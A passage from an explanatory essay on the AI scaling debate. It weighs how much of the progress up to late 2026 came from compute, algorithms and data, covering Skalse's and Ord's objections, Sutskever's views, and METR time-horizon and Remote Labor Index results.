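| Later refinements, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% | Assumed not |
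| All together | About 3,360 | 100% | |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, which saves compute.

If these projections are right, two changes that helped more as developers added compute account for much of what looked like a steady stream of new algorithms. Forethought illustrates this with the earlier version's figures. Between 2017 and 2025, a developer at the leading edge would have seen efficiency rise about 21,400-fold, doubling every seven months. One who never used more than 10¹⁸ operations would have seen it rise 155-fold, doubling every 13 months.

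The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline architecture. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The series becomes about 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no progress when compared with ordinary transformers, because it is always twice as efficient as they are.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them, so capabilities stagnate if compute stops growing. But it also suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because those were the runs they were working with. With fixed compute, they might have found algorithms that made better use of small runs. In that case, past gains cannot show how fast algorithms would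 have improved without the growth in compute.

Both sides of the scaling debate can cite these results. Most of the transformer's advantage appears only with a great deal of compute, as Gwern's argument implies, but the same compute would have achieved much less without the transformer. Gwern's alternative was to use older recurrent networks. If GPT-3's final run cost $12 million, an LSTM projected to need 352 times the compute would have cost roughly $4 billion. The hypothesis therefore depends heavily on someone first finding a scalable architecture.

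#### How far to trust the split

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the projection for 2023 extends results from small training runs across about five orders of magnitude, and that the dependence on scale might change over that range. Forethought points out that the gain from mixture of experts probably grows with scale as well. The exact size of that gain is unclear, since one study it cites estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and another a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰.

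The other large gap is data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that it is misleading to call all progress not explained by compute "algorithmic". Patel and Han found larger gains from data than from model design in their small experiments, but they warn against concluding that design mattered little. They think design mainly helped by making huge training runs possible, because it kept them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Measurements of efficiency at small scale don't capture that contribution.

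A study using a different method attributed more of the progress to compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and estimated how scores varied with training compute, release date and developer. Increasing compute tenfold multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. Progress shared across the field had the same effect as increasing compute 7.5-fold, while the compute used to train the best models grew about 5,000-fold. They concluded that compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, although it explained only 32% of the variation among all the models.

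The 5,000-fold figure looks too high. Mertens and colleagues compare Meta's Llama 2 70B, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations to train, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. That increase would mean GPT-4.5 used some 200 times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. With a 500-fold increase, compute would still outweigh shared progress by about three to one on a logarithmic scale. More seriously, Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from parameters and training tokens, which leaves out the compute that reasoning models use for each answer, and their data end just as those models were becoming important.

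In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the highest score developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and the best later training of the time. They used about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026, fitting this limit to earlier models and testing it on later ones. The limit stayed almost the same on four of six benchmarks but kept rising in math, so pretraining compute is not the whole explanation, at least for math.

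Compute's share of AI progress is uncertain because it depends on how fast software improves. Epoch AI's best guess is that software, including data and post-training, improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Compute grows fivefold a year, so it would account for most of the progress if software improved twofold and less than a third if software improved fiftyfold.

### The main arguments against strong scaling

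In 2023, Skalse collected ten arguments against strong scaling, but stressed that none strongly refuted it. Some are only reasons for caution. People have often misjudged which problems are hard for machines, and they tend to overestimate programs that produce fluent language. A method can also make progress on a problem without being able to solve it. Decision trees, for example, can correctly classify 45% of the pictures in a standard image collection, but they cannot reach 99%. These are good reasons to doubt confident forecasts, including forecasts that scaling will fail.

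His best objection is to the claim that a large enough language model will *eventually* predict text as well as possible. A lookup table that stored every passage in its training text, along with what came next, could also reach any level of accuracy with enough text and memory. Nobody could build such a table, so eventual success doesn't show that a method is practical. The argument for scaling also depends on networks improving fast enough with a practical amount of data and compute, which is close to the fourth premise that nostalgebraist had questioned.

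Other arguments on the list concern what networks can learn. Skalse cites the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking requires symbols that combine by rules, as words do in a sentence, so anyone who can think of a blue block on a red one can also think of a red block on a blue one. Skalse suspects that ordinary training does not teach networks to represent things this way. For example, a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers from odd examples alone may fail on even numbers, because the last digit was always 1 in training. A person would see the rule at once. He also notes that GPT-3 could play chess but could not solve a small maze described in words, which suggests that it had memorized many chess positions instead of learning to search.

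One commenter replied that several of these arguments would also show that people are not generally intelligent, since people forget things too and neurons' firing does not look much like symbols. The commenter also argued that some text records reasoning, so the simplest program that predicts it well may have to reason. Skalse answered that a brain is not a blank slate trained the way a neural network is. He agreed that a network could represent symbols in principle, but doubted that training would produce them, because a very large collection of shallow rules might predict text well enough without them.

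The mathematical proofs of 2026 are strong evidence that networks can handle more than memorized cases, though the networks that produced them were trained on more than text prediction. Skalse's last argument, that networks tend to forget old material as they train on new material, has held up better, since developers were still not relying on continual learning in 2025.

#### Ord on the cost of scaling

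In *The Scaling Paradox*, Toby Ord argues that greater accuracy requires disproportionately more resources. If accuracy is the reciprocal of loss, the 2020 scaling laws imply that the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the text as the 11th and the parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem manageable if the resources it requires grow faster than the third power. Ord concludes that the scaling laws are impressively smooth but show "poor but predictable scaling". He similarly points out that o1's charts look like straight lines only because the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy takes several times as much compute as the last.

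Ord adds that better algorithms reduce the compute needed without changing how steeply it rises. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues partly contradict this, because switching from LSTMs to transformers did change the slope. He seems to be right about the refinements after 2017 that they tested together, since these barely changed the slope.

This objection, as Ord says, concerns the price of scaling, not whether it works. A small fall in loss could still make a model much more valuable to customers, and early progress might fund later training runs. But he suspects that the inefficiency means better methods exist, since a person becomes generally intelligent without reading the whole internet. If someone found such a method and ran it on today's data centers, models' abilities could jump. That discovery would be compatible with Gwern's hypothesis, but it would refute the claim that developers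 need only enlarge existing models.

#### Sutskever on returning to research

Ilya Sutskever was one of the first people to bet on scale, so his change of emphasis attracted attention. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expected another age of research from 2026, give or take a few years. By then he had left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion, so he had a commercial interest in the view that new ideas would matter more than the largest budget.

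In early 2026, in the first year of his new age, OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining was exhausted. But if gw is right about the cause, the improvement came from research and scaling together.

A week later, Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Sutskever, made a related argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Patel (2025) pointed to the companies that build practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that developers would not need to teach models these skills in advance if they were close to a system that learned as people do. The need for such training is evidence that the models of 2025 did not learn like people on the job. It is weaker evidence against scaling, since practice on enough different tasks might produce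 a more general ability to learn, as Gwern had predicted.

### What the models of late 2026 show

METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that the model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR had to write longer tasks to keep up with the models because most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

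A doubling every 3.6 months is roughly tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from earlier in 2026, had already calculated that rate, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. The post expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a developer's compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%, but if it uses half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

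The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of work by giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. That is a sixteenfold increase in about a year, though the best model still falls short of the professional on most projects.

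These results rule out some pessimistic forecasts, because systems descended from GPT-3 did not stall at short answers or at tasks that resemble their training text. But the scores reflect the combined effect of everything developers changed. The Center for AI Safety, for example, tested the newer models with stronger scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long project. Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% may have come from that software.

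Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and math, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. It found no similar speed-up on WeirdML, a test that does not give models outside tools, although it had only about a year of earlier results for comparison. This pattern suggests that reinforcement learning caused much of the acceleration. But METR's November report also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, and scores rose on the Remote Labor Index, which covers freelance work that a program often cannot check.

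A direct test would start with base models of different sizes, give each the same reinforcement learning, reasoning time and tools, and then remove these one at a time. This would be extremely expensive at the scale of the leading models. Ivanov's study of open-weight models comes closest to separating the causes, but it distinguishes only between better text prediction and everything else.
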